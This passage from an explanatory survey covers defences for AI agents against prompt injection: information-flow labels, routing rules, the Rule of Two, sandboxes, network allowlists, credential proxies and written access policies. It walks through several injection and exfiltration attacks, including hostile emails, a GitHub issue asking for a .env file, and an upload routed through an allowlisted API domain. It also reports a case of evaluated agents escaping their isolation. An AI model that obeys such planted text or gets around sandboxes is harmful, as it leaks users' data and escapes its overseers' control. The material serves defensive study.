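FIDES keeps one label for the planner's whole context, the join of the labels on everything in it. This revives the low-water-mark rule, which K. J. Biba of MITRE, an American research organisation, published in 1977. Under this rule, a program that reads low-integrity data drops to that data's integrity level, so after reading untrusted data it may no longer authorise an action that requires trust. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) note in *Conflux* that LOMAC, a system that brought the rule to ordinary computers in 2000, ran into the same conflict between security and usefulness that agents now face.

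In this version of the Project X task, the planner reads every result directly. Its context starts as T because the system prompt and the user's request are trusted.

1. **Label the result.** The planner calls `read_emails`, and the software labels the eleven messages U, because strangers can write to the mailbox.
2. **Propagate the label.** The messages join the context, whose label changes from T to U. Whatever the model produces next is also U.
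3. **Check the policy.** The model proposes a call to `send_email`. Before running it, the software compares the call's labels with the policy for that tool.
4. **Act or stop.** If the labels satisfy the policy, the software sends the email. Otherwise it blocks the call and tells the planner, which can try something else.

The check in step 3 works whether or not the model has detected an attack. It also blocks this email when there is no attack, a problem that the rest of FIDES is meant to solve.

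### The two policies

Write a tool call as *f*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), where *f* is the tool and the *a*'s are its arguments. Let int(*f*) be the integrity of the context in which the planner chose the call, and int(*a*ᵢ) the integrity of an argument. The policy for consequential actions, such as paying a bill or deleting a file, allows the call only if

int(*f*) ⊔ int(*a*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ int(*a*ₙ) = T

In other words, both the decision to act and every detail of the action must come from trusted data.

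The confidentiality policy applies to calls that send data out. If the call sends *a* through a channel that the people in *R* can read, the policy allows it only if

*R* ⊆ readers(*a*)

so that nobody receives anything they couldn't already read.

On its own, the confidentiality policy doesn't stop an injection from triggering a call, but it limits what the call can leak. The policy for consequential actions, on its own, lets an agent send private data to a new person as long as the decision came from trusted data. Users often want this, since people share documents deliberately. Security researchers call this property robust declassification, which means that private data can be released but an attacker can't cause the release. A developer who wants the strongest protection can require both policies, but then the agent can't share a private document with a new reader even when its user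 asks.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example of a leak that could happen without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer the unanswered emails in an inbox. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, the people allowed to read its draft reply are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the confidentiality policy stops the agent from sending it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the allowed readers would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out.

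### Labels in Microsoft's products

In May 2026 Microsoft added an experimental feature called FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. The main example in Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) is an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker files a public report with an instruction at the bottom to read `.env`, a file that holds secrets, and post its contents as a comment.

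The software labels the report untrusted and public. Suppose the model reads it and follows the attacker's instructions. The software allows the call to read `.env`, since reading a file doesn't reveal it to anyone else. But the file's contents are private, so the context is now both untrusted and private. The policy for `post_comment` allows only public data, so the software blocks the comment or asks the user to approve it. If the attacker had asked the agent to overwrite a file instead, the policy for `write_file` would have blocked the call because the context was untrusted.

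Someone has to supply the labels that these protections need. GitHub's connector for AI agents can now mark content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and from private ones as private and trusted. For tools that provide no labels, Microsoft has released a gateway that adds them. To connect a new service, a developer must describe each tool's output, write a function that carries labels from arguments to results, and write or choose a policy. In Agent Framework, a tool that the developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public, which is the least safe default. Microsoft has asked developers whether to reverse this default.

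### Hiding untrusted results from the planner

As in the dual-model pattern, FIDES can store untrusted text in a variable and show the planner only the variable's name. It does this only when the text would make the context's label more restrictive. For example, if a tool returns a list of bank transactions, the planner might see the dates and amounts, which the bank generated, but only a variable name for each description, which the sender wrote. The context stays trusted, and the planner can still use the dates and amounts to decide what to do.

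The planner has three ways to use a variable. It can pass the variable to another tool unread. It can have a quarantined model answer a question about it, and the answer goes into a new variable with the same untrusted label. Or it can open the variable and read the text, which makes the context untrusted.

Sometimes the planner needs only one small fact from the text. Costa and colleagues describe a user who wants a calendar event created if any of the latest three emails contains a meeting request. The planner can have the quarantined model check for such a request and answer only yes or no. Software enforces this format through constrained decoding, which prevents the model from generating any token that doesn't fit. The planner then reads the answer. If it is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the details into another variable and passes that variable to the calendar without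 reading it.

A yes or no carries at most one bit of information and a choice from a list of eight at most three (log₂ 8), which is too little to hold an instruction. FIDES records the format in the label, so a policy can distinguish an untrusted yes or no from an untrusted paragraph. The developer may then let the planner act on the yes or no as if it were trusted. Treating selected untrusted data as trusted for some purpose is called endorsement.

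A hostile email could still produce a false "yes" and an unwanted meeting. The answers to twenty yes-or-no questions about the same text can also carry 20 bits in total, enough to pick out one item among a million. The safest uses are those where every permitted answer has a harmless result.

### The Project X task under FIDES

For the Project X task, the FIDES planner can make the same calls as in the dual-model version and has the same protection against forwarding the inbox or creating a mail rule. If the planner did open the hostile email, its context would become untrusted, and the policy for consequential actions would block `create_mail_rule`.

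The project lead's address is harder to protect. Costa and colleagues suggest a policy for messages that requires a trusted recipient but allows an untrusted body, since otherwise the agent could never send a summary of anybody's emails. This policy blocks the attacker's address because it came from an untrusted email, but it blocks the real project lead's address for the same reason. The label records where an address came from, not whether it is correct. The user would have to confirm the address or type it in.

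The false budget figure gets through, because it is in the body.

Under a strict confidentiality policy, reader sets could also let an attacker stop the task without stealing anything. The attacker could do this by sending one email with "Project X" in the subject line. That email's readers are the user and the attacker. If the quarantined model summarises it together with the project team's emails, only the user is in all the reader sets, so the summary can't go to the project lead or the attacker.

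### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested looser policies than this. For consequential actions, they checked only whether the planner chose the call in a trusted context and ignored the labels of the arguments. An email could be sent if it passed either that check or the confidentiality policy. A planner that kept its context trusted could therefore have sent the summary to either the real project lead or the attacker's substitute, so the results below provide little evidence about swapped recipients.

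The team compared three planners. The basic planner reads every result. The strict planner stores results in variables and can't inspect them or ask a quarantined model about them, while FIDES can do both. The table shows the injections that succeeded against GPT-4o. The completion rates are averages over AgentDojo's four environments with the policies on and no attack under way.

| Planner | Injections, no policies | Injections, with policies | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, o1 |
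|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 0 | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| Strict | 0 | 0 | 45.9% | 20.2% |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 | 50.0% | 60.8% |

With the policies on, no injection succeeded against any planner. Without them, FIDES allowed 21, because nothing stopped its planner from opening an untrusted variable and carrying on as before. That is no better than a much simpler defence in which the model discards the tools it doesn't expect to need, which allowed 20. Labels need a policy to have any effect. (Costa and colleagues write in their introduction that every planner allowed practical attacks without policy checks, but their results show that the strict planner allowed none. It also couldn't do much.)

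The zeros exclude a few cases that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks but the researchers, after checking by hand, did not. In some, the policy had blocked the call that AgentDojo counted. In others, the injection only made the agent tell the user that a certain hotel was gorgeous and worth a visit. The policies don't cover what the agent says to its user, and if the user booked the hotel because of the recommendation, the attack would arguably have succeeded.

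Under the same policies, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o and 16 points more with o1, an early reasoning model. Without any policies, the basic planner completed about 84% with either model, so even the better FIDES result meant giving up more than a quarter of the tasks. Some failures were mistakes, such as confusing variable names, and current models would probably make fewer. Others happened because the policies worked as designed. In the banking environment, 44% of tasks require the planner to look at data before it can choose its next step, and many of them consist of reading a file and doing what it says, which even a better model can't do without breaking the policy.

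### Counting approvals as well as completed tasks

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object to this kind of comparison. It credits the protected agent with a task only if none of its calls breaks a policy, but it lets the unprotected agent make any call. Real products don't let unprotected agents do that. GitHub Copilot's chat, for instance, runs read-only tools by itself but asks the user to approve the rest. A fair comparison would also count how often each agent has to ask the user for approval.

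The team, which includes several of the FIDES researchers, did this on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini. It also tested a successor to FIDES called PRUDENTIA. The number of approvals is the total over all the tasks that each agent completed:

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic, with labels and policies | 35.5% | 32.4 |
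| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | about 17 |

On this measure, labels make an agent more useful because the software can allow safe actions without human approval. The argument is good for agents that would otherwise need approval for every consequential action, but weaker for those whose developers are content to let them run unsupervised.

PRUDENTIA enforces the same policies as FIDES but shows the planner each tool's policy and the label on its own context. Before opening a variable, the planner must explain why it needs to. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data. Suppose an email lists ten jobs that each need a consequential action. The user can endorse the email once, before the planner opens it, instead of approving ten separate calls.

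In the Project X task, the planner could ask the user to endorse the one message that names the project lead, which would let the legitimate address through. But endorsing a message also endorses anything hidden in it, so the user needs to see the whole text and read it carefully. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of such prompts to future work. They decided against a matching option to release private data in bulk, because whether sharing is appropriate usually depends on who is asking and why.

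The gains vary with the model. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals against 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2% against 75.7%). On WASP, a benchmark of injections on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, no attack diverted PRUDENTIA, and it never needed an approval. The same attacks diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. WASP is an easy test for this design, though, because its user tasks are posting a comment or upvoting a post, and the planner can do either without reading what strangers wrote.

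### Distinguishing one sender from another

FIDES blocks the legitimate address because its integrity label has only two values, and every email gets the same one. But mail systems can often verify who sent a message, and *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses this information to decide, for each task, which sources may supply which arguments.

ROPE starts from a list of every tool that changes something and the arguments through which an attacker could do harm, such as the recipient of a payment. Each of these arguments has a default rule. When the user makes a request, a model called the router reads the request and this list, along with facts about the user's account, but no untrusted data. It can replace a default with a rule that suits the task. The main choices are:

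- the value must appear in the user's request;
- it may also appear in content from a verified source that the user named;
- it may also appear in the user's own records, such as past orders;
- it must equal one particular value.

The agent then works normally, with no limits on what it reads. Before each call that changes something, ordinary software checks that each guarded value appears in a text that the value's rule accepts. The match can't just be part of a longer string, so the check rejects `evil.com` if the accepted text contains only `notevil.com`. Rewording an injection doesn't affect the check, because the software compares the proposed value only with accepted texts.

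In one test, a user asks the agent to download a document that Lily shared by email, summarise it, and email her the summary. The router names Lily as a source. Her address appears in her own verified email, so the agent sends her the summary. DRIFT, a defence that predicts the agent's steps from the request, guessed the wrong address for Lily and sent the summary there.

The Project X user asked the agent to send the summary to "the project lead named in the thread", and anyone can write to the thread. ROPE would probably block the email, because the request names no verified source for the address. If the user had written "the project lead named in Dana's email", ROPE could accept an address from Dana's message and reject one from the attacker's, because the attacker can claim to be Dana in the text but can't send from Dana's account. If Dana's email contained several addresses, an injection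 could still steer the agent towards the wrong one, but not towards the attacker's own address.

Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn, using 60 user tasks and 560 attack cases. The results with GPT-4o-mini as the agent were:

| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 49.6% |
| ROPE | 36.7% | 0.3% |
| ROPE's default rules, no router | 25.0% | 0.0% |
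| Every value must be in the request | 18.3% | 0.0% |
| Any value the agent has come across | 35.0% | 30.6% |

Across four models, attacks against ROPE succeeded 0.2% to 0.3% of the time, and agents using it completed up to 84% as many tasks as undefended agents. Agents using CaMeL completed none of the tasks on this benchmark. Attacks optimised by a program against each defence had almost no effect on ROPE, but on one model they raised the success rate against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5%. All four models are old and weak by current standards, so a newer one would follow fewer injections and finish more tasks with or without ROPE. The difference between the rows for ROPE and for its default rules is more informative, because it shows how much usefulness comes from fitting the rules to the request.

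That gain depends on the router, which in these tests was Claude Opus 4.8. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote the rules, it relaxed 67 defaults, compared with two for Opus, and the attack success rate rose to 5.8%. A developer can prevent the router from relaxing any defaults. This reduced the attack success rate to zero for every router tested, but with the weaker routers the agent completed only 15% to 18% of its tasks.

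Some legitimate values have no source that ROPE can accept. In one task with no attack, the user asks the agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it. The account number appears only in the bill, which an attacker could have altered, so ROPE blocks the payment. Across both benchmarks and all the models, ROPE had blocked something in 96 of the failed tasks, and refusals of this kind accounted for 83 of them.

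### Requiring everyone's permission

Conflux, from November 2026, replaces the trusted label with a list of the people whose information influenced an action. It allows the action only if the organisation's existing access-control system would let every one of them perform it. If *D* is the set of people who influenced action *a*, the rule is

allow *a* only if every person *u* in *D* has permission for *a*

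The agent may therefore do only what everyone it has read from is permitted to do, so reading from another person can reduce its authority but never increase it. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt point out that this is a version of Biba's rule in which trust depends on the action. In their example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record with the status given in Ben's report. The update goes ahead if both Ava and Ben may edit customer records, whether or not Ben is trusted for other actions.

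In the Project X task, Conflux would stop the forwarding rule because the stranger who suggested it has no permission to create rules in the user's mailbox. It would also stop a rule that the user asked for if the agent had read the stranger's email first. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt therefore propose planning the order of steps so that the agent performs sensitive actions before it reads anything from people who lack permission for them. Separate checks decide who may receive messages such as the summary, based on who may see the content and whether the people concerned have consented.

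This approach appeals to organisations because they don't have to write new policies for their agents, but they do need accurate records of who wrote what. If Ava copies an attacker's text into a new document and the system records only Ava as the author, the attacker is no longer listed and the rule no longer protects anyone.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt measured how much the quality of these records matters in 351 simulated scenarios that did not use a language model. The agent could complete the task securely in 208 of them. When the records listed everyone who might have written each document, the lists averaged 8.6 people and Conflux wrongly blocked 35 of the 208 tasks. When the records listed only the verified authors, the lists averaged 3.1 people and Conflux blocked none of those tasks. With either kind of record, Conflux stopped all 48 attacks in the set, which all succeeded when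 the software checked only the requester's permissions. There is no comparable evidence from real agents yet, because the AgentDojo runs for Conflux covered only tasks that read data without changing it.

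## Sandboxes, network limits and separate credentials

Fixed plans and labels require developers to build the agent around them. Most shipped agents use a simpler structural control. The model may read anything and choose its own steps, but the program that carries out those steps runs in a sandbox, where the operating system or a virtual machine blocks access to files and network addresses outside a set boundary. An injection can still take over the model, but it can do less afterwards.

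### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The theft fails if any one is missing. External communication is easy to overlook, because an agent that can load an image or show the user a link can leak data in the web address. A single tool can also supply all three. For example, GitHub's connector for agents could read public bug reports, read private code and publish changes where the attacker could see them.

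Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously. A person, or some other reliable check, has to supervise it.

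Property C is broader than Willison's third capability. An offline agent that reads public bug reports and can delete a company's files avoids the trifecta but still breaks the Rule of Two.

The Project X assistant has all three properties, since it reads strangers' emails, searches a private mailbox and sends messages. Meta's main example is a very similar email bot, and its three remedies work as follows on Project X:

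- *Remove A.* The assistant reads emails only from trusted senders. A stranger's injection never reaches the model, so all four attacks fail. But the summary also leaves out anything from a new contractor, and a trusted colleague could forward a hostile email without noticing.
- *Remove B.* The assistant has no access to private data. This rules out the task.
- *Restrict C.* The assistant sends email only to trusted recipients, or after the user has checked the draft. With a list of recipients, it can't forward the inbox to an outsider or send the summary to one. It also has to lose `create_mail_rule`, which changes state without sending anything at the time.

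The last remedy doesn't prevent the false budget figure. Meta classes misinformation in an agent's response as a lower-consequence outcome that the rule doesn't cover, but the consequences might be serious for a project lead who plans around the wrong budget.

### Agents that need all three properties

An email assistant is of little use if it can't read strangers' emails, see the mailbox or send anything, and many other agents have the same problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends weighing such restrictions against lost usability in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). Meta concedes that some popular uses fit the rule badly, such as background tasks when nobody is available to approve actions.

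One reply is that an agent can have all three properties at different times. Meta's limit applies to a single session, which ends when the agent restarts with an empty context. An agent can also switch properties within a session. For example, it might research a topic on the open web, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening any internal documents. An injection from the web would still be in its context but could not send the documents anywhere. If the software later restored the connection, the attack would work again.

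Another reply is to give the properties to different components. Either way, the split fails if untrusted text crosses it and the receiving side trusts that text. Suppose one session summarises the Project X emails and a fresh session reads the summary and sends it. The summary may contain an injection, so the fresh session also has property A. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) warns of the same mistake in multi-agent systems. If the main agent trusts a sub-agent's report more than a raw web page, an attacker can use the sub-agent to make an injection look more trustworthy.

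### File-system isolation

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox for the shell commands that Claude Code runs. The sandbox is enforced by the operating system, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Its limits also apply to every program a command starts, so an injected script can't escape them by launching another script.

By default, a sandboxed command can change files in the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. A hijacked agent can therefore still delete or sabotage the project. It can also read many files elsewhere on the computer, including secret keys, unless the user blocks access to them.

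Commands inside the sandbox can run without user approval, which reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. Fewer prompts are more convenient and may help people pay attention to those that remain, but the figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

As of October 2026, Claude Code's sandbox was off by default, did not work on native Windows, and covered only shell commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, the built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, while local connectors and automatic scripts run with the user's full access. If the user blocks sandboxed commands from reading a key file, the built-in reading tool can still open it. The sandbox therefore doesn't meet the reference monitor's requirement to check every action. To put one boundary around everything, a user has to run Claude Code itself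 inside a container or virtual machine.

Willison reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had made auto mode, in which a model reviews actions in place of the user, the default on several paid plans. Many users therefore get model review by default but have to turn on the operating system's boundary themselves.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has a stronger boundary because its users are less likely to understand shell commands. It runs code in a virtual machine with its own operating system, where only the folders the user has shared are visible. The user can share a folder as read-only, or let the agent edit files but not delete them. An agent hijacked by prompt injection can still damage any file it is allowed to edit.

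At first, Cowork's whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so any failure at startup made Cowork unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent loop outside and kept code execution inside. By August 2026, the built-in file tools, web fetching and connectors in Anthropic's desktop application also ran outside the virtual machine, where approval prompts, administrators' policies and a network list controlled them. Another drawback of the virtual machine is that companies' own security software can't see inside it.

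Sandboxes can also have faults. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites an incident in which OpenAI was internally evaluating agents with reduced safeguards in the model. The agents got around their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident did not involve prompt injection, but an injected agent could look for the same kind of gap. In Anthropic's products, the standard isolation software has held up, and the failures have been in components Anthropic wrote itself.

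### Outbound network limits

File isolation and network isolation depend on each other. Without network limits, an agent can send out any secret it can read. If its file access is unrestricted, it can get network access by changing a file that another program later runs outside the sandbox.

A sandboxed command in Claude Code has no direct internet connection and can reach only a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes on traffic. The proxy checks each destination against a list of permitted domains, and the user can decide whether to allow others. The `ping` attack on Claude Code should fail in this sandbox because `ping` would have no route to the attacker's server.

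Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has no network access by default when it runs commands on the user's computer, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. In the cloud, a setup phase can download the software the project needs, and then the agent works offline unless the user has enabled internet access.

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example in which planted text asks the agent to run a script that sends the project's latest commit message to an outside server. A list of permitted domains would stop this if it left out that server. Users can also restrict the kinds of web request the agent makes, such as by letting it fetch pages but not post data. This helps less than it seems to, because a request to fetch a page can carry stolen data in the address.

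ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode applies network limits to a general assistant. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026) dates its announcement to February 13, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. It is optional, and OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes it as a setting for people and organisations with sensitive data. As of late October 2026, it worked as follows:

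- ChatGPT could read only stored copies of web pages. Opening a live page sends a request to its owner, and an injection could hide private data in that request.
- ChatGPT couldn't download files for analysis or fetch images from the web.
- Agent mode and deep research, which carries out long web searches, were unavailable.
- On personal accounts, ChatGPT couldn't use connected apps in ways that conflicted with these protections. In larger organisations, administrators chose which apps remained available.

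Lockdown Mode keeps A and B of the Rule of Two and restricts C. Injections can still reach the model through a stored page or an uploaded file and make its answer wrong. Users can turn the mode off for a single chat, and it doesn't affect Codex's network access. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the mode stops every leak, particularly through apps that remain enabled. It advises administrators not to let an app write anything unless they can confirm that an attacker won't see the result.

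Network limits do little to protect the Project X assistant, because it has to reach the mail server and all four attacks go through that server. A list of allowed domains can't block email to the attacker without also blocking email to the project lead.

### Credentials held outside the agent

A credential, such as a password or an access token, proves to a service that a request is authorised. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested how easily an attacker could steal one by tricking an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like ordinary setup instructions. One step was to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs.

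Because the employee had entered the prompt, this was a direct injection, and Anthropic found nothing unusual in it for a classifier to catch. A network limit could have blocked the transfer, and a limit on file access could have kept the agent from reading the credentials. Keeping the credentials out of the agent's environment entirely is safer still.

The web version of Claude Code handles access to GitHub this way:

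1. The sandbox holds a limited credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy.
2. When the agent wants to upload code, it sends the request and this credential to the proxy.
3. The proxy checks the credential and the request, including whether the code is going to the permitted branch, a separate line of work in the project.
4. If the request passes, the proxy adds the real GitHub token and forwards it.

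An injected agent can't steal the GitHub token because the agent never has access to it. The agent can still upload malicious code to the permitted branch, since the proxy will add the token to that request too. Holding credentials elsewhere therefore prevents theft but doesn't solve the confused deputy problem. How much an attacker can do with the token's permissions depends on the proxy's other checks.

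Other products also limit the agent's access to credentials. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available during setup and removes them before the agent starts work. Chrome's browsing agent can have the browser sign in with a saved password, but the model can't read the password, and the user must confirm the sign-in. Some agents can also browse while logged out, so they have no account to misuse.

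OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends giving agents short-lived credentials, each for one task and one service. If something goes wrong, the company has to stop the agent and revoke its credentials separately, because a token may still work after the agent stops, and revoking it doesn't stop work already under way.

For Project X, the mail service could issue a token that permits reading and sending but not changing settings. The agent then couldn't create a forwarding rule even if a developer had left `create_mail_rule` among its tools. It could still forward the inbox, because forwarding uses the same permissions as the user's task.

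### A separate environment for each application

An assistant with many connected apps often keeps all the apps' instructions and data in one context, where a hostile email can affect how the model uses a cloud drive. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) gives each app its own process, model and memory, and connects the apps through a central hub.

Suppose the user asks to email a report that is stored in a cloud drive:

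1. The hub's planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the available apps. It chooses the email app and notes that the drive may be needed.
2. The hub starts the email app in its own process, and gives it only the data that it needs and the user agrees to share.
3. The email app's model asks for help with finding a file. Ordinary software puts the request into a fixed format and passes it to the hub.
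4. The hub asks the user for permission, with a warning if the request doesn't match its plan. If the user agrees, the drive app handles the request in its own process.
5. The file returns through the hub, again with the user's consent.

The models never communicate directly. Apps must declare the format of their requests and responses in advance, and the software drops anything that doesn't fit. Some formats allow free text, which could carry an injection from one app to another, so Wu and colleagues rely on the user to inspect that text.

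In one test, an email contained instructions for the assistant to steal confidential files from the user's Google Drive and then delete the emails that would reveal the theft. The attack worked when the apps shared one environment. With IsolateGPT, the email app needed the user's permission to reach the drive, and the attack failed.

The team also ran 1,598 attacks from an extended version of an existing benchmark, using GPT-4. Without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. With isolation, 7.6% led to a permission request, and every request carried a warning. The study didn't measure how often real users would refuse. IsolateGPT scored about the same as the shared system on ordinary tasks, and added less than 30% to the running time of three-quarters of requests. Current models would probably resist more of these attacks on their own, but the boundary between the apps doesn't depend on the model's resistance.

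IsolateGPT isn't designed to stop an injection from taking over the app that reads it. In the Project X task, the hostile email, the private messages and the tools for sending email are all in the email app, so the attack doesn't need to cross from one app to another. The user would have to notice the attack when IsolateGPT asked for consent to send an email.

Chrome applies a similar idea to websites. Parker describes a gating function that decides which sites are relevant to each task and sorts them into two sets. The agent can read sites in the read-only set, and can also click and type on those in the read-writable set. The browser doesn't show the model content from other sites, such as an advertisement embedded in a shop's page. The agent can therefore take data only from sites in these two sets, and send it only to the read-writable ones. When the model writes a web address itself,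 a fixed check allows only known public addresses, to make it harder to hide private data in them.

The first version, in December 2025, tracked only the read-writable set. In a later account, Google Cloud still lists the restriction to relevant sites among the main protections of Chrome's agent. This restriction works well against a recipe site that tries to make the agent open the user's bank website, but less well against a hostile review on the shopping site where the agent is buying something. If the Project X user reads email in the browser, the attacker's message is on the same site as the rest of the inbox and the "Send" button.

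### The settings of a sandbox are a policy

Somebody has to decide which folders, domains and apps the sandbox lets the agent access. The sandbox enforces those decisions even when they are wrong, and a wrong decision can be hard to recognise.

Claude Cowork's list of permitted domains included `api.anthropic.com`, which Cowork needs in order to reach its own model. An outside researcher showed how an attacker could use that entry:

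1. The attacker gets a file with hidden instructions into the user's shared folder. The file also contains a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account.
2. Claude reads the file and follows the instructions. It collects other files from the folder.
3. Claude uploads them to Anthropic's file storage service with the attacker's key.
4. The network proxy sees that the destination is `api.anthropic.com` and lets the upload through. The files arrive in the attacker's account.

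The virtual machine and the proxy both worked as configured. Anthropic concluded that permitting a domain permits every function available there, which in this case included uploads to any customer's account. It kept the domain on the list but added a second proxy inside the virtual machine. This proxy accepts requests to that domain only if they carry the session's own token, so it rejects requests made with the attacker's key.

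Wildcards make an allowlist harder to get right. In Codex, `*.example.com` permits every subdomain of that site, and `*` permits any public site that the user hasn't denied. OpenAI (2026) published some of its internal Codex settings, which permit `*.openai.com`, deny the text-sharing site `pastebin.com` and require approval for unfamiliar domains. If a company permitted `*` and denied only `pastebin.com`, an attacker could use another text-sharing site. Even with the narrower `*.openai.com`, an attacker could exploit an unsafe service on any of the permitted subdomains.

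A permission rule can also weaken the sandbox. Suppose a Claude Code user adds a rule that always allows `curl`, a program for sending and fetching data. Inside the sandbox, the proxy still limits where `curl` can connect. But when the sandbox blocks a command, Claude can ask to run it again outside, and according to Anthropic's documentation, the same rule approves the retry without a prompt. An injected agent could then send data to any server. The user can prevent this by turning on strict sandbox mode, which disables such retries.

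Claude Code also runs commands without a sandbox if the sandbox fails to start, unless the user has configured it to stop. Companies can set these options centrally so that individual developers can't loosen them, and OpenAI does this with Codex for its own staff. Central settings protect the company from a careless developer, but an administrator's mistake then affects every developer.

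## Access rules written by people

Unlike a sandbox's network list, software that checks an access policy at the tool call can distinguish an email to the project lead from one to an attacker, because the recipient's address is one of the call's arguments. But the software enforces the policy as someone wrote it, including any mistakes.

The policies in this section are mostly standing policies, which people write in advance and which apply to every task.

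### The parts of a rule

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a small language for such policies, which they have since revised. Each rule has four parts:

- The *effect* is either allow or forbid.
- The *tool* is the one the rule applies to.
- The *conditions* restrict the arguments. They can compare numbers, look a value up in a list or match text against a pattern, and the author can join them with "and", "or" and "not".
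- The *fallback* determines what happens instead of a blocked call. The software can stop the agent, ask the user or send the model a message. By default it sends a message with the reason for the refusal, so that the model can try something else.

When the model produces a tool call, the software checks it as follows:

1. It selects the rules for that tool.
2. It tries the forbid rules. If the arguments meet the conditions of any of them, it blocks the call and runs that rule's fallback.
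3. It tries the allow rules. If the arguments meet the conditions of any of them, the call goes ahead unchanged.
4. It blocks any call that matched no rule.

Step 4 is called default denial. No model takes part in the check, which added about 0.002 seconds per task in the team's tests on AgentDojo. (An earlier version of the language also gave rules priority numbers, and tried forbid rules first only among rules of equal priority.)

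It is useful to have a notation for what a policy *P* permits. Let *L* be the set of all calls that match at least one allow rule, and *F* the set of all calls that match at least one forbid rule. The set of calls that *P* allows is then

*A*(*P*) = *L* ∖ *F*

that is, everything in *L* that isn't also in *F*. A new policy *P*′ is at least as strict as *P* if *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*). Everything that the old policy blocked, the new one blocks too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts this as an advantage of explicit policies, since people can tighten one without reopening an old hole. Retraining a model offers no such assurance.

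### Four rules for the Project X assistant

A company might write this policy for the office assistant:

```
1  allow   read_emails       when days <= 7
2  allow   send_email        when to matches "^[a-z.]+@ourfirm\.example$"
3  forbid  send_email        when to == "all.staff@ourfirm.example"
                             fallback: ask the user
4  forbid  create_mail_rule  always
                             fallback: stop the agent
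```

The pattern in rule 2 accepts letters and dots followed by the company's own domain, and nothing before or after. The all-staff address fits that pattern as well, but the software tries rule 3 first and asks the user. Rule 4 may look redundant, since default denial would block the tool anyway. It has two uses. It stops the agent at once, and it still applies if somebody later adds a rule that allows the tool. (It also lets an attacker halt the task with one email, which is a nuisance but not a theft.)

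The user's own task passes. The search covers seven days, and the project lead has a company address. The injections have mixed results.

To forward the inbox, the agent first searches for recent emails on all subjects. Rule 1 allows this because it limits only the number of days. The agent then tries to send the emails to the attacker's address, but no rule matches, so the software blocks the call. The recipient swap fails in the same way if the attacker is an outsider, but succeeds if the attacker is a colleague. The false budget figure gets through because the email goes to the right person and nobody could have known the correct figure when writing the rules. The call to `create_mail_rule` matches rule 4, and the agent stops.

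Now suppose the company hires an outside contractor as project lead. The assistant refuses to send the summary, the user complains, and an administrator removes the condition from rule 2 so that the assistant can email anyone.

| Injection | Original policy | `send_email` to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Forward the inbox to an outsider | Blocked | Succeeds |
| Swap the recipient for an outsider | Blocked | Succeeds |
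| Swap the recipient for a colleague | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Falsify the budget figure | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Create a forwarding rule | Blocked | Blocked |

This one edit has made two attacks possible again, including the worst of those that use only the expected tools. The company should instead have added a fifth rule that allows only the contractor's address. It could also have explicitly forbidden outside addresses, with a list of exceptions. Loosening rule 2 would then have changed nothing, because the software checks forbid rules first.

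### Rules from an organisation, a developer and a user

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) distinguishes product-level permissions, which are the same for everyone who uses an agent, from user-level permissions. An office assistant may need both, plus rules from the user's employer. The employer would normally want its rules to be binding, so that the developer and the user can add restrictions but can't loosen the employer's.

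The surest way to get this result is to require every layer to allow the call:

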